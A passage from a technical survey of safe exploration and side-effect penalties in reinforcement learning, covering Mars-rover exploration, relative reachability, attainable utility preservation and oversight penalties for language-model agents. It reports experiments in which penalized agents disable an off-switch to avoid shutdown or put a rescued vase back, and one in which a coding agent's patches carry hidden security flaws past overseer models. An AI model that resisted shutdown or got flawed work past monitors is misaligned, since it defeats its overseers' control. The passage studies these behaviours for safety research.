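Most exploration methods send the agent to states it has rarely visited and assume that the task is *ergodic*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can always come back. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that most physical systems violate this assumption. For example, a helicopter that crashes can't return to the states it was in before.

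Their agent has a *belief* β, which is a probability distribution over possible world models. It leaves a home state s₀ under an exploration policy π_o, and at a random time T an operator calls it back. The exploration policy is acceptable if there is a return policy π_r such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\; \mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\left[\Pr\nolimits^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}(\text{reach } s_0)\right] \ge \delta$$

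Here P is a world model drawn from the belief, S_T is the agent's state when the call comes, and δ is the *safety level*. With δ = 0.98, the agent must have at least a 98% chance of getting home.

The agent has to use the same return policy in every world it considers possible. Suppose it knows that one of two roads leads home and the other is a dead end, but not which is which. A way back exists in both possible worlds, yet the agent has only an even chance of choosing it.

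Averaging the possible worlds into a single model also fails, because it can overstate the rover's chance of getting home. Suppose the only way home is up a slope, and the rover assigns an 80% probability to being able to climb it. In the average model, each attempt succeeds 80% of the time, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get up eventually. In reality, if the first attempt fails, every later one will too, so the chance of getting home is 80% however many times the rover tries.

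Deciding whether an acceptable policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in all cases. To prove this, Moldovan and Abbeel turn a standard logic puzzle into a map. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. On the map, the way home crosses one clause after another, and each road is open only if its variable has the right value. The agent has a chance of getting home only if such an assignment exists.

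They therefore use the average model after all, but subtract a correction for each uncertain move, so that the result never overstates the chance of return. For a move that the agent believes will succeed with probability q, the correction is 2q(1 − q). For the slope, this is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A failed attempt leaves the rover where it was, so the calculated chance v of getting up satisfies

$$v = -0.32 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2\,v \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = 0.6$$

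Without the correction, v would be 1. The corrected figure errs on the safe side by putting the risk of getting stranded at 40%, twice the true risk of 20%. A program first finds the return policy with the highest v from each state and then the most informative exploration policy that satisfies the corrected constraint. Both steps are efficient to compute.

### A rover that can descend more than it can climb

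Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45° but up slopes of only 5°, so it could descend up to 20 metres from one square to the next but climb only about 1.75 metres. It started with a rough map from orbital measurements and measured nearby heights more precisely as it drove. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the heights fell over 15,000 steps, measured as a reduction in entropy.

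| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety constraint learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the uncorrected average model with a safety level of δ = 0.98 did no better. A safety level of 1 was impossible to satisfy. The safety constraint also increased the share of squares the agent explored in random grids with obstacles.

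These results don't show how often a rover with δ = 0.70 would get stranded, because they cover only one map. The program also replans after every step, using the rover's current position as home. The constraint therefore limits the risk of each plan rather than of the whole journey, and small risks can add up, as they did in the drone's four-step example.

### Inferring the safety of unvisited ground

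*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) makes the problem easier by assuming that the agent already knows where each action leads. The agent doesn't know each state's *safety score* r(s), which must stay at or above a threshold h. For example, a rover's model includes only where each move leads, so the rover knows that driving north takes it to the next square north. It doesn't know the heights of the squares, which determine whether the move is safe.

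The agent can judge a square it has never visited because the score is assumed to be smooth, changing by at most L per unit of distance. If measurements show that the score in square s′ is at least l(s′), then square s is safe if

$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$$

where d is the distance between them. For example, if a score is at least 3 points above the threshold and can change by at most 1 point per metre, every square within 3 metres is safe. The lower bound l comes from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a value for every location with an error band. The band is narrow near measurements and wide far from them.

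The agent starts from a set of squares that it knows to be safe and can travel between. It adds a square only if the square passes three tests:

1. **Safe.** Its predicted score is at or above the threshold, even in the worst case.
2. **Reachable.** One action leads to it from a square already in the set.
3. **Returnable.** A path through safe squares leads from it back to the set.

The agent then considers the squares where a good measurement could enlarge the set, drives to the most uncertain one, measures it and repeats the tests. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe square and eventually explores all the ground it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. It will never discover a safe plateau across a gorge if every route there is unsafe.

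The agent needs a starting set so that it has a safe place to take its first measurement, but the set can be as small as one square where the agent can stay put. The score must also vary smoothly between squares. Otherwise, the agent could learn nothing about a square by measuring the one next to it.

### What happens without each test

Turchetta and colleagues tried the method on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a hill the rover could not climb and a crater it could not leave. They divided the area into squares 1 metre wide. The rover could climb slopes of 30°, but they set the threshold at 25°, a rise of about 47 cm per square. Each explorer ran for 525 rounds or until it first attempted an unsafe move.

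| Explorer | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move |
| No return test | Soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target |
| No slope test | Crossed the crater's rim and attempted an unsafe move |
| No preference for squares that could enlarge the set | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move |

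The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because Turchetta and colleagues used much narrower error bands than it requires. The half-width of a band is √β_t standard deviations, and the theorem sets

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$$

where B limits how irregular the score can be, γ_t is the most that t measurements can reveal, and δ is now the accepted probability of an unsafe visit. Even if γ_t were only 1, β_t would exceed 100,000 at the hundredth measurement with δ = 0.05. The rover would hardly ever leave its starting area. In the experiment, β was always 2. For a slope that only just passes the test, the Gaussian process then still leaves about an 8% chance that it is steeper than 25°. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the assumed smoothness to get both safety and useful exploration.

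A return test can also be too strict. In the corridor, it would confine the robot to cells 3 and 4. This would keep the robot off the ice but also stop it from reaching the charger, because getting there means going down a step it cannot climb back up.

### A penalty that outweighs any reward

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma let their agent make irreversible changes as long as these don't lead to failure. To enforce this, they choose a penalty so large that no reward can make an unsafe action worthwhile.

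Suppose rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and every action has a certain outcome. An unsafe action leads to failure at most H steps later, whatever the agent does in between. After failure, the agent receives −C at every step, forever. With discounting, a constant reward that never ends is worth 1/(1 − γ) times its size. The first H steps account for a share 1 − γ^H of that total, and all later steps for the remaining γ^H. An unsafe action earns r_max until failure in the best case, so its value cannot exceed

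$$\frac{(1-\gamma^H)\,r_{\max} - \gamma^H C}{1-\gamma}$$

After a safe action, the agent can avoid failure forever. At worst it earns r_min at every step, so the value is at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is always better if

$$(1-\gamma^H)\,r_{\max} - \gamma^H C < r_{\min} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if H is 10, and about 151 if H is 500. A longer delay requires a larger C because the agent discounts a later penalty more when it chooses the action.

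The formula doesn't involve a world model, but a model lets the agent receive the penalty in imagined runs instead of through real failures. An engineer still has to specify which states count as failures.

Because a learned model can be wrong, the theory uses a model that predicts a set of possible next states and assumes the worst one will occur. If the set always contains the true next state, and the worst-case value of some action is at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest worst-case value is safe. Far from the training data, the set may have to be so large that no action meets this condition, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing.

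The working version, called SMBPO, is less cautious. It trains several neural networks on the agent's experience, starting with data from random actions, and uses them to simulate runs of 10 steps. It averages their predictions because assuming the worst hindered exploration.

SMBPO was tested on four simulated walking robots. Three had to avoid falling over, and the fourth had to avoid touching the ground with its head. SMBPO earned similar or higher rewards than four model-free safety methods, with far fewer violations. The paper shows these results as curves averaged over five training runs and gives no totals. The same model-based learner without the penalty learned about as fast but had more violations, so having a model was not enough to match SMBPO's safety. Raising the penalty C reduced violations further but slowed learning.

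### Staying safe under every plausible model

SMBPO's robots still fell during training. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, keep the worst case in the working method as well. Their agent learns a model with error bands and treats every model within the bands as plausible. It may use a policy π only if

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{Q}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d$$

where 𝒬_n is the set of plausible models after n episodes, J_c is the expected total cost of an episode, and d is the limit. The cost might be one point per collision.

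Among the policies that pass, ActSafe picks the one that leads to where the models are most uncertain. The new data narrow the bands, which improves the worst case and allows more policies to pass. After a set number of episodes, the agent starts maximising reward. An agent that sought reward from the start might never collect the data that would show a better policy to be safe.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. The proof requires smooth dynamics, a known cost function and at least one policy known to be safe at the start. The guarantee limits the *expected* cost, so if a collision costs 1 point and ends the episode, a limit of 0.1 still allows one episode in ten to end in a collision. The bound on the number of episodes also contains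 the sixth power of episode length, which grows 64-fold when the length doubles.

In simulation, ActSafe used Gaussian processes as models and explored a pendulum and a cart with a pole for ten episodes each without incurring any safety penalties. A version that relied only on the single best estimate did incur penalties, but it earned more reward in the end.

For robots that rely on camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks like those in Dreamer. An untrained network cannot predict which actions are safe, so the agent first gathered data for 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total, without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. Afterwards, it broke the safety limits far less than the comparison methods did. In three further tasks where rewards were rare, it exceeded the limit only once.

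### Learning without resets

ActSafe returns the system to a starting state after every episode, which nobody can do for a rover on Mars. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, developed a method that learns in one continuous run. Every plan must satisfy

$$x_h \in \mathcal{X} \;\text{ for } h < H, \quad x_H \in \mathbb{X}_n, \quad \text{for all } f \in \mathcal{F}_n \text{ and all disturbances}$$

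The predicted state x_h must stay within the permitted set 𝒳 and end in 𝕏_n, a set known to be safe. This resembles Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter, but here the same plan must work under every plausible model in ℱ_n.

The plan must also lead somewhere informative under at least one of these models. The agent may not get there, because it doesn't know which model is right. But if it ends up far from where that model predicted, the error provides information about the dynamics. The agent is safe in either case because the plan allowed for every plausible model.

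The full algorithm, SageDynX, replans as soon as it has a useful measurement. It always keeps a safe route back but rarely has to take it. It stops exploring once the best reward it can guarantee is close to the best it could possibly get, so it doesn't have to learn the dynamics everywhere.

The guarantee is stricter than ActSafe's, but it requires designers to know more beforehand. With high probability, the system never breaks a constraint, and within a finite time it finds a policy that is nearly optimal over the planning horizon. Designers must supply limits on the disturbances and on how irregular the dynamics can be, and a starting set where a known controller keeps the system safe under every plausible model. The near-optimality result also requires them to know the dynamics inside this set almost exactly. If small errors grow from one step to the next, the bound on learning time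 can increase exponentially with the horizon.

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated drone that had to trace a heart shape despite aerodynamic disturbances, and on a simulated racing car. They measured how far each controller deviated from an agent that knew the exact dynamics. Over ten runs, SageDynX's total deviation was about a tenth as large as that of either a controller that never updated its model or one that explored first and pursued the task later. The tests used a finite sample of models in place of all the plausible ones.

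### What took the place of experience

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, describe a basic conflict in safe exploration. An agent may have to enter unsafe states to learn an accurate model, but to avoid them all it would need to know every danger beforehand. Several of the agents above did avoid danger without having experienced it, though only in simulation:

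| Agent | Avoided danger from the start? | Prior knowledge or data |
|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel's rover | Yes, in the runs shown | Orbital map, rule for which slopes it can climb |
| Turchetta and colleagues' rover | Yes | Result of each move, slope limit, smooth terrain, safe start |
| SMBPO's walking robots | No | Definition of failure, data from random actions |
| ActSafe with Gaussian processes | Yes | Known cost, smooth dynamics |
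| ActSafe with a camera | No | 200,000 steps without a safety penalty |

The successful agents also all faced a danger that was an extreme value of a quantity they could measure safely, such as a slope or an angle, and somebody had told them the limit. A rover can learn from gentle slopes how the terrain rises and predict a steep one without driving on it. The bag of sweets had no such quantity, so Nakamura and colleagues had to record real spills. The walking robots show that a definition of failure is not enough if the model is poor at first and the agent doesn't plan for the worst case.

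Prior knowledge can also be wrong. In the corridor, the ice begins abruptly at the edge of cell 5. A robot that measured its grip in cells 3 and 4, and assumed that grip changes gradually, would predict a good grip in cell 5 and drive onto the ice. The error bands would not reflect this risk, because the robot calculates them from the same assumption.

Latyshev and colleagues accept a small number of violations in training instead. Their agent, SPOWL, plans with a learned model but also has a separate policy trained to be safe. It follows the plan only if it estimates that the plan's first action is at least as rewarding and at least as safe as the policy's choice. This check protects it from some errors in the model, but the agent learns to estimate safety from violations that have already happened.

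## A breakable vase: penalties for side effects

Every technique described so far needs somebody to define failure, whether as an overflow, a crash or a spill. A household robot can do damage in too many ways for anyone to list. If its designers reward it for crossing a room quickly and forget to mention the vase on the shortest path, the robot has no reason to avoid it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) observes that side effects may be more alike across tasks than the tasks themselves, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. This suggests using a general penalty that doesn't name each kind of damage. The best-known proposals penalize an agent for changing what it could still do afterwards.

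### Counting the states that a broken vase rules out

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each step:

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here r is the task reward, s′ is a *baseline* state, d measures how much the actual state differs from the baseline, and β weights the penalty. One option is the *inaction baseline*, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start.

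To measure the difference, they first define how easily the agent can get from a state x to a state y:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

N is the number of steps that policy π needs to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount between 0 and 1. Without discounting (γ_r = 1), R is the best achievable probability of ever reaching y. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all states:

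$$d = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x} \max\{0,\; R(s'_t;x) - R(s_t;x)\}$$

Here m is the number of states, and x stands for each of them in turn.

Suppose a square room has corners A, B, C and D, in that order around the walls, and a vase stands between A and B. A robot at A can reach B in one move by breaking the vase, or in three moves through D and C without breaking it. The room has eight states, because the robot can be in any of four corners with the vase intact or broken.

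A robot that has done nothing is still in A with an intact vase, and it can reach all eight states from there, including the four with a broken vase. After taking the direct route, it can no longer reach the four states with an intact vase, so without discounting the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. The detour leaves all eight states reachable, so its penalty is 0. If the robot loses a point for each move and the run ends at B, it loses 1 + 0.5β points on the direct route and 3 on the detour, so it takes the detour if β is above 4.

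With discounting, the penalty also depends on how far the robot is from other states. At γ_r = 0.99, the penalty for breaking the vase is about 0.49. The first step towards D has a penalty of about 0.006 because it takes the robot further from some of the other states.

A large enough reward can outweigh this penalty, so a robot can still break eggs for an omelette. A constraint like the exploring rovers' return test would forbid that. An older penalty, *unreachability*, has a related fault. It equals 1 − R(s_t; s′_t), so it reaches its maximum as soon as the agent can no longer get back to the baseline state. Once a robot has broken an egg for the omelette, breaking the vase too adds nothing to the penalty.

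The relative reachability penalty grows with the damage, but not in proportion. With two vases, the room has 16 states. Breaking one vase makes 8 of them unreachable and breaking both makes 12 unreachable, so the penalties are 0.5 and 0.75. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first adds more to the penalty than breaking the other ninety-nine together. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That would help, but it requires some of the information about human preferences that the method was meant to do without.

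### A rescued vase and a plate of sushi

Krakovna and colleagues compared the inaction baseline with two others. The *starting-state baseline* is the state at the start. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have resulted if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing. They trained a Q-learner on small grids for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and measure.

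In *Sushi*, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. The robot can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, every state that contains the dish counts as lost once the person has eaten it, so the robot knocks the dish off the belt. The other baselines already include the person eating the dish, so the robot leaves it alone.

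In *Vase*, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the robot earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, the robot earns its points and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behaviour known as *offsetting*. It does this because the penalty compares the current state with a world where the robot did nothing and the vase broke. Rescuing the vase makes that world slightly harder to reach, so with discounting the robot receives a small penalty at every step until it undoes the rescue. The stepwise baseline penalises the rescue only once, when it happens, so the robot gains nothing by undoing it.

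In *Box*, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it into a corner is quicker, but pushing it to the right leaves it movable. Neither push is fully reversible, because the robot ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability therefore gives both the same penalty, and the robot pushed the box into the corner with every baseline. The results for discounted relative reachability were:

| Baseline | *Sushi* | *Vase* | *Box* |
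|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the dish away | keeps the vase safe | avoids the corner |
| Inaction | leaves the dish | puts the vase back | avoids the corner |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the dish | keeps the vase safe | avoids the corner |

On a scale from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the best possible, the two failures in the table scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in *Sushi* and 0.98 in *Vase*, so in those two worlds a penalty with a badly chosen baseline was much worse than no penalty. *Box* was the only world where a penalty could improve the score much, because the agent without one scored 0 there.

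The successes also somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure that included safety. A designer who has forgotten about the vase has no such measure, so the experiments show that a suitable β exists but not how to find it.

### When doing nothing is a bad yardstick

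The stepwise baseline misses delayed damage unless the agent predicts further ahead. If a robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, breaking has become what happens if the robot does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use *inaction rollouts*, which are predictions of what would follow if the agent did nothing from now on. For each state x, they average its reachability over the whole rollout:

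$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R(s^{(k)};x)$$

Here s^(k) is the state reached from s after k steps of doing nothing. The penalty compares these averages for the actual state and the baseline state.

Even with rollouts, an agent may have no reason to prevent a side effect it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to leave the house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the robot receives a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the robot is outside, a broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The inaction baseline, in which the robot never left the house, does give it a reason to close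 the door.

The robot undoes its own effects both when it closes the door and when it puts the rescued vase back on the belt. But rescuing the vase was its task, while the draught was incidental, and neither baseline accounts for this difference. Undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline would handle both cases correctly because it penalizes only changes that the agent cannot reverse. However, it would also let the robot carry all the furniture into the garden without penalty, since the robot could carry it back.

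Doing nothing can also be disastrous. If a robot driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the stepwise baseline would not penalize the robot for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but they concede that such defaults are hard to define without referring to the task.

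### What the first agents took from a model

Relative reachability requires knowing what would happen if the agent did nothing and how easily the agent can reach each state from every other state. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect simulator of the outcomes of doing nothing, and left removing the need for this simulator to future work. The agents did not use a model to determine how easily they could reach each state.

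The agents learned from their own moves which states could be reached from which others. They first assumed that no state could be reached from any other. After a move from s to s′, they recorded that any state with a known route to s also had a route to everything reachable from s′. This works only if the same action in the same state always has the same result.

The resulting table is closer to a world model than to a Q-function for one task. It covers every pair of states, although it does not give the route between them. A room with four positions and 20 breakable objects has about 4 million states, so its table would need about 18 trillion entries. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the exact measure is impractical beyond small grids, and suggest using a set of representative states.

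Learning the table this way does not protect anything during training. The agents started with random moves, and the penalty depended on the state they had already reached, so it came only after any damage was done.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid the table of pairs. In their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with its task. The agent learns a Q-function Q_i for each, and its reward becomes

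$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where ∅ means doing nothing for one step and λ is the weight of the penalty. Dividing by the value of doing nothing keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose the robot in corner A has two auxiliary goals: to reach C with the vase intact, and to reach C whether or not the vase is intact. Each goal is worth 0.9ⁿ if the robot can achieve it in n steps, counting the current one.

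| Action in A | C with intact vase | C with any vase | Penalty with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Walk to D | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Walk to B, breaking the vase | 0 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

This calculation doesn't use a transition model, because the Q-values already summarise what can follow from each action, including doing nothing. An agent with trained Q-values could calculate the penalty before it acts.

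Walking to D incurs a small penalty even though it brings the robot closer to both goals, because AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues do this to keep the agent easy to correct. If doing nothing would lead to somebody switching the agent off, avoiding shutdown increases its ability to achieve other goals, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues ran an off-switch test with the inaction baseline and found that agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for any change left it alone. They object that penalizing gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

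Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five gridworlds, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary reward functions. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person and disabling an off-switch. It also had to rescue a vase without putting it back on its belt, and to let a pallet reach a person. One version of AUP used only learned Q-values. The other planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. The relative-reachability agent planned the same way and used the inaction baseline.

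| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with a model | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The comparison between the methods is weaker evidence against relative reachability than it looks, because Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used AUP's stepwise baseline and penalized gains as AUP does.

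In the off-switch test, the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch before a shutdown. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent is on and a discount of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing on the first step is worth 249, because a Q-value is calculated for the best possible behaviour afterwards, which includes disabling the switch on the next step. The penalty is based on this difference of 1, although the difference between staying on and being shut down is about 250. The planning agent uses its model to predict what happens if it *keeps* doing nothing, so it finds the full difference. Learned Q-values therefore replaced the model for immediate damage but not for this delayed effect.

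Surprisingly, random goals work, and five of them were enough in the crate world. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting a few arbitrary goals often protects the one the designers failed to specify. Designers must also choose the weight λ carefully. An agent with λ above 1 never finishes its task, because reaching the goal ends the episode and with it every auxiliary goal.

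### AUP in SafeLife

Each level of the gridworlds had a few dozen states and one obvious side effect. *SafeLife* is a game with billions of states, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, but none for sparing the fragile green patterns around them. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) states that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds like this one.

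Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation (AUP) to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. Their agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each observation into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning a Q-function for this reward, then trained on the actual task with the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps. They compared this agent with one trained without a penalty using PPO, a standard model-free method. They measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

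| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher than PPO's |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

The agent cut side effects on every task, and on two of them it also earned more reward. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the same version of AUP had just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28%, in a separate test of different settings on the first task, and because all these agents were evaluated on the levels they had trained on, usually eight per set.

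A much simpler penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting state, prevented more damage than AUP when the task was to remove cells and when there were many green cells, but the agent earned less reward. In those tasks, only the agent changes anything. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the simple penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing, which is the same weakness the starting-state baseline had in smaller worlds.

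Some results remain unexplained. With four or eight auxiliary goals, AUP did worse than with one, the opposite of what happened in the gridworlds. When Turner and colleagues raised the final λ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

### Learning the value of an intact vase

AUP needs no transition model when it acts, but it has to learn its Q-values through experience. In the gridworlds, the agent explored at random for 4,000 of its 6,000 episodes to do this. In SafeLife, it acted for 1.1 million steps without any side-effect penalty. Either agent could cause damage freely during that time, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AUP "can still make expensive mistakes during training".

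An agent that has never broken a vase can only guess how breaking one would affect its auxiliary goals. A world model containing the single rule that broken vases stay broken would let it predict the effect without breaking one.

Turner and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. Designers could first train an agent to handle vases, clean floors and operate equipment, then reuse the resulting Q-functions as auxiliary goals in a more ambitious task. The agent would start that task already sensitive to damage in those areas. It would still have learned about vases by breaking some, but those could be cheap or simulated.

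### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The measures so far define side effects by comparing states, without saying why the comparison matters. Krakovna and colleagues start from a reason: people may want the agent to do something else in the same room later. A robot that has broken the vase cannot afterwards put flowers in it. They therefore add a reward for being able to complete a future task, drawn at random from all possible goal states:

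$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and N_i(s) is the number of steps needed to complete it from s. D(s) is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that, as if the current task could end at any step.

On its own, this reward makes the robot in *Sushi* take the dish away, because some future task might involve sushi. The remedy is an imaginary second agent that has done nothing so far. Both agents now set out for the same future goal, and the real one gets the reward only when both have arrived. The sum becomes

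$$\sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\right]$$

where s′ is the state of the idle agent. If the person has eaten the sushi in the idle agent's world, that agent can never complete a sushi task, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the dish. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world, an agent with no task of its own then does at least as well by following the baseline as by interfering.

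In such a world, the method also gives the same incentives as relative reachability. With n steps from the actual state and n′ from the baseline, the lost reward is γ^n′ − min(γⁿ, γ^n′), which equals the relative-reachability term max(γ^n′ − γⁿ, 0). The theory therefore justifies the older measure, but the new method shares that measure's weaknesses. Because the method discounts and uses the inaction baseline, an agent using it would probably also put a rescued vase back on the belt. The 2020 experiments did not test this.

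The experiments included *Sushi*, *Box*, a vase on the shortest path, and a puzzle in which the agent collects coins among two or three boxes. The coins disappear when collected, so the task itself is irreversible. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode. The approximate version replaces exact calculation with a small neural network.

| Auxiliary reward | *Sushi* | Vase | *Box* | Two boxes | Three boxes |
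|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Approximate, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The approximate version removed about two-thirds of the side effects in the hardest puzzle, where the exact version could not run. These agents also needed less outside help than the 2018 agents. They estimated the outcome of doing nothing from the times they had done so, and assumed nothing would change in states where they had never tried it. This worked about as well as a perfect model on these grids. In the house with the open door, a robot that had never waited outside would assume the vase was safe.

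The choice of β was also more realistic. For the exact agents, Krakovna and colleagues used the highest value at which the agent still earned the full reward for its task. A designer can find this value without knowing what the side effects are.

| Agent | Outcome of doing nothing | What remains achievable |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, 2018 | perfect model | learned from moves |
| AUP with a model, 2019 | perfect model | learned Q-values |
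| AUP without a model, 2019 and 2020 | learned Q-values | learned Q-values |
| Future tasks, 2020 | experience of doing nothing | learned from moves |

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) surveyed these penalties in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They found the early results promising for some kinds of side effect, but traced several unsolved problems to basic design decisions.

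### Penalties for language-model agents

Recent work has extended the idea to agents built on large language models, which have no list of states and usually no Q-functions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes five separate objectives in strict order of priority. An AUP-style limit on side effects comes fourth, after deferring to people, keeping the off-switch accessible and telling the truth, and before the task. The proofs depend on accurate estimates of all five, so measuring side effects is still a problem.

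Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace AUP's Q-values with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of a cautious default action. A feedback rule sets the weight of the penalty:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

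Here ℓ_t is 1 if the last action turned out to be harmful and 0 if not, α is the acceptable rate of harm, and η is the step size. This addresses the complaint that nobody knows how to choose λ. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below α if the default action is harmless and the overseers never give another action exactly the same score as the default.

In the main test, a coding agent proposed three patches for each of 300 real software problems. In about half the cases, the most thorough patch contained a hidden security flaw. The default was the least thorough patch.

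| Choice of patch | Flawed patches accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rule met its targets well, but with a 5% target it solved few problems that the default would not have solved. In the text adventure *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a 15% target cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% of steps without lowering the reward.

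The method is better suited to frequent, minor harms than to a broken vase. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so the penalty keeps weakening until the next harmful action. Overman and Bayati consider the method poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It also keeps AUP's formula but loses much of what the formula measured, because an overseer's score can reflect how suspicious a patch looks, whereas an auxiliary Q-value estimates what the agent could still achieve after acting.

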